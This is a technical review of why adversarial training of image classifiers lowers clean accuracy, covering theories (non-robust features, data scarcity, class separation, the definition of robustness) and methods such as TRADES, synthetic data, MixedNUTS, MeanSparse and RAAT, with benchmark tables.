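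The theorem covers every possible classifier, so it holds no matter how much training data is used. Tsipras and colleagues also prove a result about training a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) on this task, with a slightly larger η of at least $4/\sqrt{d}$. Ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives $p$ for both. Adversarial training does this by giving every weak feature zero weight, which lowers clean accuracy by about five points when $p = 0.95$.

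They looked for the same behaviour in a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored every pixel below a certain correlation. This pattern fits the theory. But the accuracies they report for the adversarially trained classifier can't all be right, because its robust accuracy on test digits (74.65%) is higher than its clean accuracy (70.05%).

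The theorem shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict in principle. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a distribution for which no classifier is both accurate and robust. The theorem explains the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 only if photographs also contain many faint patterns that predict the label and that an attacker can reverse.

### Non-robust features in photographs

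Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that they do. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

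A non-robust feature helps predict the label on clean inputs but not under attack. In the worked example above, the first feature is robust because its correlation with the label only falls from 0.90 to 0.84 under attack. Each weak feature's correlation goes from 0.03 to −0.03, so it is non-robust. Ordinary training does not favor robust features over non-robust ones, because it only rewards a feature for predicting the label.

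Their best-known experiment tests whether such features are real properties of photographs or just quirks of one network.

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and pick a class at random, say "cat".
2. Find a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network label the image a cat.
3. Store the perturbed image with the label "cat". To a person it looks like a mislabeled dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

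Ilyas and colleagues found that the second network classified the original test images well. If the perturbations only exploited flaws in the first network, the second would have learned nothing about real cats and scored about 10% on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon repeated the experiment and reached 46.8% on CIFAR-10 and 49.2% on a nine-class version of ImageNet. Ordinary training gave over 94% on both.

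A second version of the experiment addresses the possibility that a perturbation towards "cat" makes the image look very slightly like a cat even to a person, in which case the second network could have learned from robust features. It replaces the random classes with a fixed rule, for instance that every dog becomes a "cat" and every cat a "ship". Visible dog features are now paired with the label "cat", so a network that relied on them would classify real dogs as cats and score below chance. Springer and colleagues got 21.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 38.3% on the nine-class ImageNet, where guessing gives 10% and 11%. These scores probably understate how informative the non-robust features are, because the visible features were misleading the network.

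Springer and colleagues also suspect that many non-robust features are small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless artefacts of the data set. They tested this by running the fixed-rule networks on images altered so that only features of an adversarially trained network remained useful. On CIFAR-10 the networks scored between 11% and 14%, hardly better than guessing. On the nine-class task they scored between 22% and 24%, which is more convincing.

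For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues also took an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network represented the two almost identically. Ordinary training on these adjusted images produced a network that was fairly accurate and fairly robust on the original test set. When they used an ordinary network's representations instead, the resulting network was accurate but had almost no robustness. This suggests that the lack of robustness comes partly from the data and isn't just a defect of ordinary training. They don't claim that non-robust features cause every adversarial example, and they cite Nakkiran's construction of adversarial examples that don't use such features.

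Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, consider the definition of a feature as any function of the image too general to reveal much about the data. To find something more concrete, they divided CIFAR-10 into its 3,072 principal components, which are directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the photographs vary along them. They then erased some of the components from every image and trained an ordinary network on what was left.

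| Components kept | Share of all variance | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 72% | 43% |
| All but the first 512 | 2% | 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |

Directions with only 2% of the variance are enough for 85% accuracy, but the images differ so little along them that a small perturbation can erase the differences. In another test, Prach and Lampert removed components 17 through 512. An ordinary network still reached 86% accuracy, but a network trained for robustness reached only 35% robust accuracy. This is the most direct evidence that photographs resemble the artificial task, at least for ℓ2 perturbations.

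An adversarially trained network can't rely on such faint patterns, and it loses accuracy because they help classify clean images. This explanation seems well supported. But the loss would be permanent only if the larger, robust patterns contained too little information to replace the faint ones. That is the case in Tsipras and colleagues' task, where the robust feature is wrong 5% of the time. In photographs, the robust patterns may be sufficient but harder to learn.

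### Too little data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that, in a simple data model, learning a robust classifier takes far more training examples than learning an accurate one, whatever the training algorithm or type of classifier. According to Prach and Lampert's summary, one example is enough for accuracy, while ℓ∞ robustness requires a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of features.

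A calculation with data of this kind shows where the difference comes from. Suppose an input has 10,000 features. Each averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 5, but the learner doesn't know which class has the +1 for any given feature. It flips the signs of the training examples from the second class, then uses the average of all the examples as the weights of a linear classifier. The attacker can change every feature by 0.5. A clean input has an average score of 10,000 in favour of its correct class, however many examples the learner has seen.

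| Training examples | Drop in score under attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 20,000 | over 99.9% | about 0% |
| 4 | about 10,800 | over 99.9% | about 29% |
| 10 | about 7,500 | over 99.9% | about 99.6% |

With one example, the weights are mostly noise. On a clean input, the noisy contributions largely cancel, and the faint signal in 10,000 features adds up. Under attack they don't cancel, because the attacker can exploit a weight that is pure noise as well as a meaningful one. More examples average the noise away. With perfect knowledge of the two classes, the drop would be only 5,000, and both accuracies would be nearly 100%. Enough data therefore removes the problem, unlike in Tsipras and colleagues' task.

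This alone explains low robust accuracy but not the loss of clean accuracy. Prach and Lampert's main theorem connects the two. For a training set the size of CIFAR-10's (50,000 examples), their construction has 23 features. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a class to each of the $2^{22}$ (about 4.2 million) combinations. The last feature is tiny, and its sign always gives the class.

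A classifier that uses the last feature is easy to learn and always right on clean inputs, but an attacker with a very small perturbation budget can set that feature to zero. A classifier that uses the rule is always right even under attack, so accuracy and robustness are compatible here. However, no learner can find the rule from 50,000 examples, which cover at most 1.2% of the combinations. It has to guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy, averaged over all possible rules, is at most 50.6%. If it ignores the last feature to be robust, its clean accuracy falls to the same level.

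Real photographs follow no such arbitrary rule, so the theorem describes a worst case. Prach and Lampert also prove that exponentially many examples always suffice if an ℓ∞-robust classifier exists, but for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image and a margin of 0.1, their formula gives 37 times $10^{3072}$, which is too many to be useful in practice. They found a milder form of the effect on CIFAR-10. They trained networks whose output can never change by more than the input does, so that they could prove when a prediction is safe from small perturbations. Each doubling of the training set raised the share of test images with such a proof by about five percentage points. The networks could fit the existing training images robustly with almost no error, so their size wasn't the limit.

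*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) applies the finite-data argument to clean accuracy. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues point out that earlier explanations relied on conflicts that persist with infinite data, and instead trace the loss to generalization from a limited sample. They prove that a method using additional unlabeled inputs removes the loss entirely in noiseless linear regression, where the target is an exact linear function of the inputs. This setting is much simpler than classifying photographs, but they also tested the method on CIFAR-10.

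Unlabeled images can help because part of robustness can be measured without labels. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into the ordinary error on clean images and the share of images that the classifier gets right but an attacker can push over its decision boundary. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, use a similar split and observe that checking whether a prediction stays the same under perturbation doesn't require the correct label. If they are right, robust training mostly lacks images, and correct labels, which are expensive to collect, matter less.

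Tsipras and colleagues' experiments on photographs and digits seem to conflict with the finding that the loss of clean accuracy shrinks with more data. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images and reduced it when there were many. Both findings can hold if the loss first grows with more data and later shrinks. Raghunathan and colleagues mention theoretical work that found this pattern for small perturbations, with no loss in the limit of infinite data, but that work's experiments used only simulated data.

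In a theoretical study, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), Min, Chen and Karbasi found that more training data can improve a robust model's accuracy on clean data, reduce it, or make it fall for a while before it improves again. They also cite a proof by Chen and colleagues that more data can widen the gap between a robust model and an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, more data reliably improves robust accuracy, but it is much less clear that it would eventually remove the loss of clean accuracy.

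### Whether an accurate and robust classifier exists

The finite-data explanation assumes that a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tried to show that one does by measuring distances between images. For every image in four data sets, they searched the training set for the closest image of a different class, using the ℓ∞ norm with pixel values from 0 to 1.

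| Data set | Usual budget ε | Twice the budget | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

In all four data sets, images of different classes lie further apart than twice the perturbation budget. These distances exclude a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images in the last two data sets.

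Suppose any two images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and a classifier gives each input the class of the closest possible image. If an attacker moves an image by less than $r$, it stays less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, so the prediction can't change. The classifier is therefore perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to such attacks. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off isn't intrinsic to image classification. They reply to Tsipras and colleagues that the classes in the artificial task overlap, whereas classes of real images appear to be separate.

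The proof is correct, but the measurements support a much weaker conclusion. The proof requires a gap between the classes across all images that could occur, but Yang and colleagues measured a finite sample. They acknowledge the difference and argue that close pairs from different classes must at least be rare if none turn up in the test sets. However, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a finite sample can look well separated even when the classes overlap completely. Under the ℓ∞ norm, two images are far apart if even one pixel differs greatly.

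Data can pass Yang and colleagues' test even when no classifier is both accurate and robust, as is provably the case for Tsipras and colleagues' task. With the numbers used above, two inputs from different classes differ in 10,000 noisy features, and the largest of these differences is practically always more than 4, while twice the budget is 0.12. A sample of many thousands of inputs would therefore pass by a far wider margin than CIFAR-10 does. Photographs with randomly assigned labels would probably pass too, apart from near-duplicates. The measurements show that some function classifies the existing training and test images correctly and robustly, but they can't show that this function would work on new photographs.

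Human vision is probably better evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Prach and Lampert argue that it proves such a classifier exists, because people classify photographs accurately and aren't affected by tiny perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues had already countered that networks have beaten people on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features that people don't notice. If so, human vision shows that robustness is compatible with human-level accuracy, but not necessarily with the few extra points of accuracy that an ordinary network achieves. Even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, today's networks may get part of their accuracy from non-robust features, and they would still lose that part in adversarial training.

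Yang and colleagues also measured how well adversarially trained networks generalize, and these measurements are more informative about the accuracy loss in practice.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | Robust, training images | Robust, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 93.81% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |

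The robust accuracies were measured with 10-step PGD, so they are probably somewhat too high. The adversarially trained network was both accurate and robust on its training images, and nearly all of the loss in accuracy appeared on new images. This agrees with the finite-data explanation, but it doesn't rule out an inherent conflict, because a large enough network could also memorise a sample from Tsipras and colleagues' task.

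Another of their experiments does show that at least part of the loss is avoidable. They added dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent it from memorising. On SVHN, this raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 91.68% to 93.05% and its robust accuracy from 54.17% to 57.90%. Since both improved, the network without dropout hadn't reached any real limit. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by 1.7 points, but robust accuracy fell slightly.

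### The definition of robustness

Some of the disagreement may be over definitions. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, points out that researchers define robustness in several ways, and that seemingly contradictory results may concern different quantities. A definition can compare the prediction on a perturbed image with the original label, the classifier's own prediction on the clean image, or the true label of the perturbed image. Most of this field measures robust accuracy against the original label.

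Liu also derives a formula that links these quantities. Let $A$ be clean accuracy, $\tilde{A}$ the accuracy on perturbed inputs and $A^*$ the share of predictions that a perturbation leaves unchanged. For classifiers and data that favour no class,

$$\tilde{A} = A\,A^* + (1-A)(1-A^*).$$

If a perturbation changes more than half of all predictions, a classifier with higher clean accuracy has lower accuracy under that perturbation. With $A^* = 0.4$, for example, raising clean accuracy from 80% to 90% lowers $\tilde{A}$ from 44% to 42%. But the formula assumes that correct and incorrect predictions are equally likely to change, and that every wrong prediction that changes becomes right. These assumptions may be reasonable for random noise with two classes. An attacker, however, changes correct predictions on purpose and leaves wrong ones alone, so the formula is of little use for adversarial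 examples.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, go further and blame the definition itself for the trade-off. Write $p(y|x)$ for the true probability of each label given an image, and $q(y|x)$ for the probability that the network gives it. Adversarial training in effect minimises

$$R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,q(y|x')\big)\Big],$$

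where $x'$ ranges over all permitted perturbations of $x$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Suppose the true probability of "ship" is 0.9 for one blurry image and 0.7 for another within its budget. A network that gives exactly these probabilities is as accurate as possible. Yet the usual definition penalises it for the 0.7, because it compares the prediction on the second image with the 0.9 that belongs to the first. The network can lower its penalty by making its predictions more uniform across the neighbourhood than the truth is. So even the true probabilities don't minimise the robust error, which Pang and colleagues consider a paradox. They propose to compare each prediction with the truth at the same point:

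$$R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x')\,\|\,q(y|x')\big)\Big].$$

With self-consistent robust error (SCORE), the true probabilities give an error of zero, and accuracy and robustness have the same optimum. In an artificial problem with one input variable and 60,000 training examples, training on the usual error produced a curve that was visibly too smooth, while training on SCORE produced one close to the true curve.

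Nobody knows the true probabilities for real photographs, so nobody can compute SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues get around this by replacing KL with a proper distance, one that obeys the triangle inequality. Then

$$\big|R_{\text{usual}} - C\big| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R_{\text{usual}} + C,$$

where the constant $C$ measures how much the true label probabilities vary within the budget. Lowering the usual error also lowers this upper limit on SCORE, but only up to a point. Once the usual error falls below $C$, the network is smoother than the truth, and lowering it further pushes SCORE up again. In their artificial problem $C$ was about 0.12, and SCORE began to rise when the usual error reached roughly that value.

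The size of $C$ also determines how much of the accuracy loss this argument can explain. If a photograph's true label is certain and no permitted perturbation changes it, then $C$ is zero and the two definitions are identical. Well-separated classes, as Yang and colleagues describe them, fit this case, and the closer a data set comes to it, the less of the loss the definition can explain. Pang and colleagues expect $C$ to be larger for more complex data sets but can't measure it. Some images are ambiguous, but a change of eight brightness levels rarely affects what a person sees in a photograph.

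Even where the probabilities vary, the effect on accuracy may be small. In the blurry ship example, "ship" is the most likely label at both 0.9 and 0.7, so a classifier that picks the most likely label can be robust and right on both images. Robustness and accuracy conflict directly only where the most likely label changes within the budget. Elsewhere, the definition can still distort training, which may lower accuracy indirectly.

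Pang and colleagues replaced KL with a squared error, as their theory suggests, and this improved leading forms of adversarial training under AutoAttack. When trained with a million generated images, their networks ranked among the best on RobustBench at the time. But a squared error differs from KL in other ways, such as putting less emphasis on images that the network gets badly wrong, so the improvement doesn't confirm that the definition caused the original loss of clean accuracy.

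## What reduces the loss of clean accuracy

Giving up robustness easily recovers clean accuracy, so a real improvement has to raise either clean or robust accuracy without lowering the other. The simplest way to make the trade is to train against a smaller perturbation budget than the attacker will have. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained ResNet-18, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 with five budgets and then attacked each network at 8/255.

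| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD at 8/255 | Under AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.09% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 20.50% | 7.12% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 28.68% | 17.95% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 36.57% | 26.78% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 43.10% | 31.29% |

These networks lie on a curve, and a better method should produce results above it, but the comparison only works within one experiment. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, also trained ResNet-18 with PGD at 8/255. Their clean accuracy was similar (82.92%), but their accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.74%, about 15 points higher than Hou and Liu's.

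### TRADES and its weight

The best-known attempt to control the trade-off is TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues built on their split of the robust error into ordinary error and boundary error:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

Robust error is the sum of ordinary error and boundary error, which counts the correctly classified images that an attack can reverse. Minimising this sum can produce a useless classifier. Suppose positive and negative labels alternate along a line in strips no wider than the attacker's budget. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no ordinary error, but its robust error is 100% because the attacker can move any point into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that labels everything positive is wrong on half the points, but its robust error is only 50% because no attack can change its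 output. Zhang and colleagues use a similar pair of classifiers to motivate weighting the two errors separately.

Gradient descent can't minimise a count of errors directly, so TRADES replaces both terms with smooth ones. If $p(x)$ stands for the probabilities that the network gives to the classes, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log p_y(x) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

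The first part is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises the network when an attack changes its prediction, even if that prediction was wrong, and the weight β sets how heavily this penalty counts. The two networks below, which each choose between two classes, show its effect.

| Network | Probability of correct class, clean | Same, attacked | Ordinary loss | KL term | Total, β = 1 | Total, β = 5 |
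|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.105 | 0.116 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Cautious | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.223 | 0.007 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

With β = 1, the confident network has a slightly lower loss than the cautious one, and with β = 5 its loss is much higher. Both networks classify this image correctly, but the same caution can lead to a wrong prediction on a harder image.

Hou and Liu trained ResNet-18 with TRADES at two weights. At a weight of 0.2, the network reached 91.49% clean accuracy but only 3.31% under 20-step PGD. At 2.0, it reached 81.92% and 41.50%. The larger weight raised robust accuracy by 38 points and lowered clean accuracy by 9.6 points, but neither network is above the curve in the first table. Ordinary PGD training at 2/255 gave nearly the same clean accuracy as the smaller weight and 28.68% under PGD, while PGD training at 8/255 beat the larger weight on both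 measures. Hou and Liu were promoting their own method and may not have tuned TRADES carefully. But they also cite Gowal and colleagues' earlier finding that changing the training budget gives trade-offs comparable to those of TRADES.

Other comparisons are more favorable to TRADES. In Wang and colleagues' tests with ResNet-18, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.9 points higher than that of PGD training, and its clean accuracy was 3.3 points lower. With a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, the gain was the same and the loss of clean accuracy was 2.1 points. RobustBench lists Zhang and colleagues' own TRADES network at 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% robust accuracy. Compared with Mądry and colleagues' network of the same architecture, its robust accuracy is nine points higher and its clean accuracy is 2.2 points lower. But those two networks come from separate projects, and the controlled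 comparisons suggest that the change of loss function explains only a small part of the nine points.

TRADES also has known defects. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that it pulls the clean and attacked predictions together even when the clean prediction is wrong. A successor, MART, treats misclassified images separately. On Wang and colleagues' ResNet-18, MART beat PGD training by 1.8 points under 10-step PGD, but the two were nearly equal under AutoAttack (46.70% against 46.74%), and MART's clean accuracy was five points lower. *THAT* (2021) observes that on data sets with many classes, most of the TRADES penalty comes from classes with almost no probability, which matter little in practice. On this evidence, TRADES is a convenient way to choose a balance between clean and robust accuracy, but it does little to improve the tradeoff.

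### More images

Training on more images raises both clean and robust accuracy, as one would expect if the main problem in robust training is a shortage of data. RobustBench lists two networks from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) that have the same architecture (WideResNet-70-16) but were trained on different amounts of data. Its CIFAR-100 list has a matching pair.

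| Data set | Additional images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 60.86% | 30.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 69.15% | 36.88% |

Every robust accuracy figure comes from AutoAttack or a slightly stronger combination of attacks. On CIFAR-10, adding the images raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7 points, far more than any change of loss function in this section.

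As Zhai and colleagues argued, the additional images don't need human labels. They can also be synthetic, and since 2021 most of the leading entries have used images from generative models. The quality of these images matters as much as their number. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with 100 million synthetic images in 2021 reached 87.50% clean and 63.38% robust accuracy. One trained in 2023 with only 20 million images from a better generator reached 92.44% and 67.31%, though other details of the training may also have improved.

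### How far more data and computation can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict where this progress ends. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, using TRADES with β = 5. They then fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data. The main one has the form

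$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of images. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second. $E$ remains however large both become. Both $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

The formulas implied that the previous record network was too large for its amount of training data. With the same training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million. Its robust accuracy was 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the old record, and its clean accuracy was almost unchanged (93.11% against 93.25%). With more computation and 300 million different synthetic images, their best network improved on both measures, reaching 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is only 1.1 points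 below that of the normally trained WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench, but this comparison understates the loss from adversarial training because the normal network is smaller and had no synthetic images.

Going much further this way looks hopeless. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching that level, which Bartoldson and colleagues take to be human performance, would need about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. Their best network took more than $10^{21}$ operations, so the prediction extrapolates by a factor of up to a billion. The plateau also depends on the estimate of $E$, which can't be observed directly. Two versions of the formula give similar estimates for perfect images, 0.48 and 0.52, which is reassuring, but both are based on the same training runs.

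To find out why a plateau might exist, three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 test images that the team's best network misclassified after AutoAttack altered them. The people got about 64% right on average. If they also classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In about 280 of these, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

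The study is small, and the researchers did the labelling themselves. They saw the clean version of each image after the attacked one, which may have made the clean versions easier to recognise and exaggerated the drop of about 25% between the two. The 90.46% figure doesn't measure human robustness, because the attack targeted the network and not the people. But the basic observation, that an attack at 8/255 on a sufficiently robust network can change what a small picture shows, doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Pang and colleagues' argument about the definition of robustness matters only for images whose correct label can change within the budget, so this observation gives it some support.

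So 100% is the wrong target for robust accuracy on this benchmark. A classifier that labeled the 727 invalid images as people do would get nearly all of them wrong and score about 93%. To score 100%, it would have to label a picture a deer when people see a horse. On the 9,273 valid images, the best network gets only 79.49%, while Bartoldson and colleagues put the upper limit for people at 96.46%. Their preliminary results suggest that attacks during training produce invalid images too. If so, adversarial training sometimes teaches a network the wrong label for an image, which could also reduce clean accuracy.

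### Mixing a robust classifier with an accurate one

Another approach leaves the robust classifier unchanged and combines its output with that of a normal one. *MixedNUTS* (2024) relies on the robust classifier's tendency to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, even under attack. The mixture might, for example, give a weight of 0.8 to the robust classifier and 0.2 to the normal one.

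| Image | Accurate classifier, "ship" | Robust classifier, "ship" | Mixture, "ship" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Attacked | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

*MixedNUTS* combines the outputs of a robust classifier and a more accurate one. The accurate classifier corrects the robust one's low-confidence errors on clean images, and the robust classifier is confident enough on attacked images to outvote the accurate one, which the attack completely fools. *MixedNUTS* widens this difference in confidence by applying a nonlinear transformation to the robust classifier's scores. A grid search sets the transformation, and neither network needs further training.

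On CIFAR-10, the mixture has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. The two purely robust networks of about the same architecture on RobustBench, trained with 50 million synthetic images, have about 93.3% clean and 70.7% to 71.1% robust accuracy. Mixing therefore gains about 1.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.0 to 1.4 points of robust accuracy. The trade-off is much better on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy rises from 75.22% to 83.08% and robust accuracy falls from 42.66% to 41.80%. Both mixtures still lose some robustness, but plain adversarial training offers no trade-off close to these. Part of the gain comes from the accurate network's large additional training sets and from its extra parameters, which nearly double the total.

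The mixture in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, listed on RobustBench, has 95.23% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 4.27 points below the best normal model. The later *MixedNUTS* has a gap of 4.31 points, and its robust accuracy is 1.7 points higher. Bunzel mistakenly attributes the 4.27-point gap to *MixedNUTS* and calls it the smallest among all robust CIFAR-10 networks under the ℓ∞ norm.

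A mixture might also make an attack designed for a single network less effective. *MixedNUTS* reports a robust accuracy of 69.71% under a version of AutoAttack adapted to its defense and 70.08% under standard AutoAttack, so adapting the attack made little difference.

### MeanSparse and its re-evaluation

*MeanSparse* (2024) adds a component to a network after adversarial training. Each filter in a network produces a channel of values, and most of these lie close to the channel's mean $\mu$. The added operator replaces values near the mean with the mean itself:

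$$m(a) = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\sigma$ is the channel's standard deviation and $\alpha$ sets the width of the band. Small variations around the mean should matter little for recognising an object, but an attacker can exploit them. With $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, an attack that moves a value from 0.05 to 0.15 has no effect on the rest of the network. In Bunzel's snapshot, a network with this operator is the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy.

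Inside the band, however, the operator's output is constant and its derivative is zero, so it can deprive an attacker of gradients. AutoAttack may then fail even when adversarial examples exist. *RobustBench* invites outside evaluations with adaptive attacks for such cases, especially where AutoAttack flags a doubtful result. The April 2026 copy of the leaderboard includes such a test for *MeanSparse*. The test combines APGD, a form of PGD that chooses its own step sizes, with a technique that substitutes a smoother function when computing the gradient.

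| Base network | Robust accuracy without the operator | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the apparent gain disappears, and the network is slightly less robust with the operator than without it. Clean accuracy is also lower, by less than 0.1 points. Part of the robustness AutoAttack had measured was therefore only gradient masking, although the underlying adversarially trained network is as robust as before. Bartoldson and colleagues' plain network ranks first again.

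### New training methods in 2026

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues weakened the training attack on images near the decision boundary, which the network classifies correctly but an attack can make it misclassify with a tenth of the usual perturbation size. Robust accuracy barely changed, and a suitable reduction in attack strength improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images reduced robustness considerably. Their method, RAAT, therefore uses smaller perturbations for images near the boundary. It also makes two altered copies of each image, attacks both, and blends the results. It then trains the network so that its prediction for this blend matches the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies.

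The table compares RAAT on CIFAR-10 with plain PGD training and with Cons-AT, an earlier method that trains the model to make consistent predictions on the two attacked copies. All figures are averages of three runs, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack.

| Method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | WideResNet-28-10, clean | WideResNet-28-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.92% | 46.74% | 87.49% | 50.96% |
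| Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% | 86.90% | 50.83% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 87.54% | 51.76% |

RAAT improves both clean and robust accuracy over PGD training, but on the larger network the clean gain is only 0.05 points. On the smaller one, Cons-AT already provided most of the improvement, and the remaining differences of 0.2 to 0.3 points are about as large as the variation between runs. Adding Wang and colleagues' two ideas to ReBAT, a stronger existing method, raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points and robust accuracy by 0.9. An ordinary ResNet-18 reaches 93% to 95% on CIFAR-10, so RAAT recovers less than a tenth of the lost clean accuracy.

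Hou and Liu claim much more for their threat-conditional network (TCN). It takes the expected perturbation budget as an additional input and uses it to rescale and shift the values in each channel. During training, the budget varies at random between 0 and 8/255, with extra weight on clean images. In their main results, a single ResNet-18 TCN has 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 84.07% and 43.10% for conventional adversarial training.

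But those two numbers come from different settings of the same network. Clean accuracy reaches 93.85% when the user sets the expected budget to zero, but at that setting PGD at 8/255 reduces accuracy to 11.68%. A defender who doesn't know whether an image has been attacked has to choose one setting, and Hou and Liu leave unknown budgets to future work. With the budget fixed at 8/255, clean accuracy is 87.44%, and the network would still be an improvement on both measures if PGD were the strongest attack.

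The improvement disappears under AutoAttack, where TCN's robust accuracy at 8/255 falls to 25.28%, compared with 31.29% for conventional training. With WideResNet-28-10, the figures are 24.47% and 37.51%. Hou and Liu nevertheless write that TCN matches or beats the best conventional network at every budget and under every attack they tried. The clearest comparison is in their first table, where conventional ResNet-18 training at 4/255 gives 88.51% clean and 26.78% robust accuracy, both slightly better than TCN's. The 20-point drop from PGD to AutoAttack also suggests that PGD missed adversarial examples that existed.

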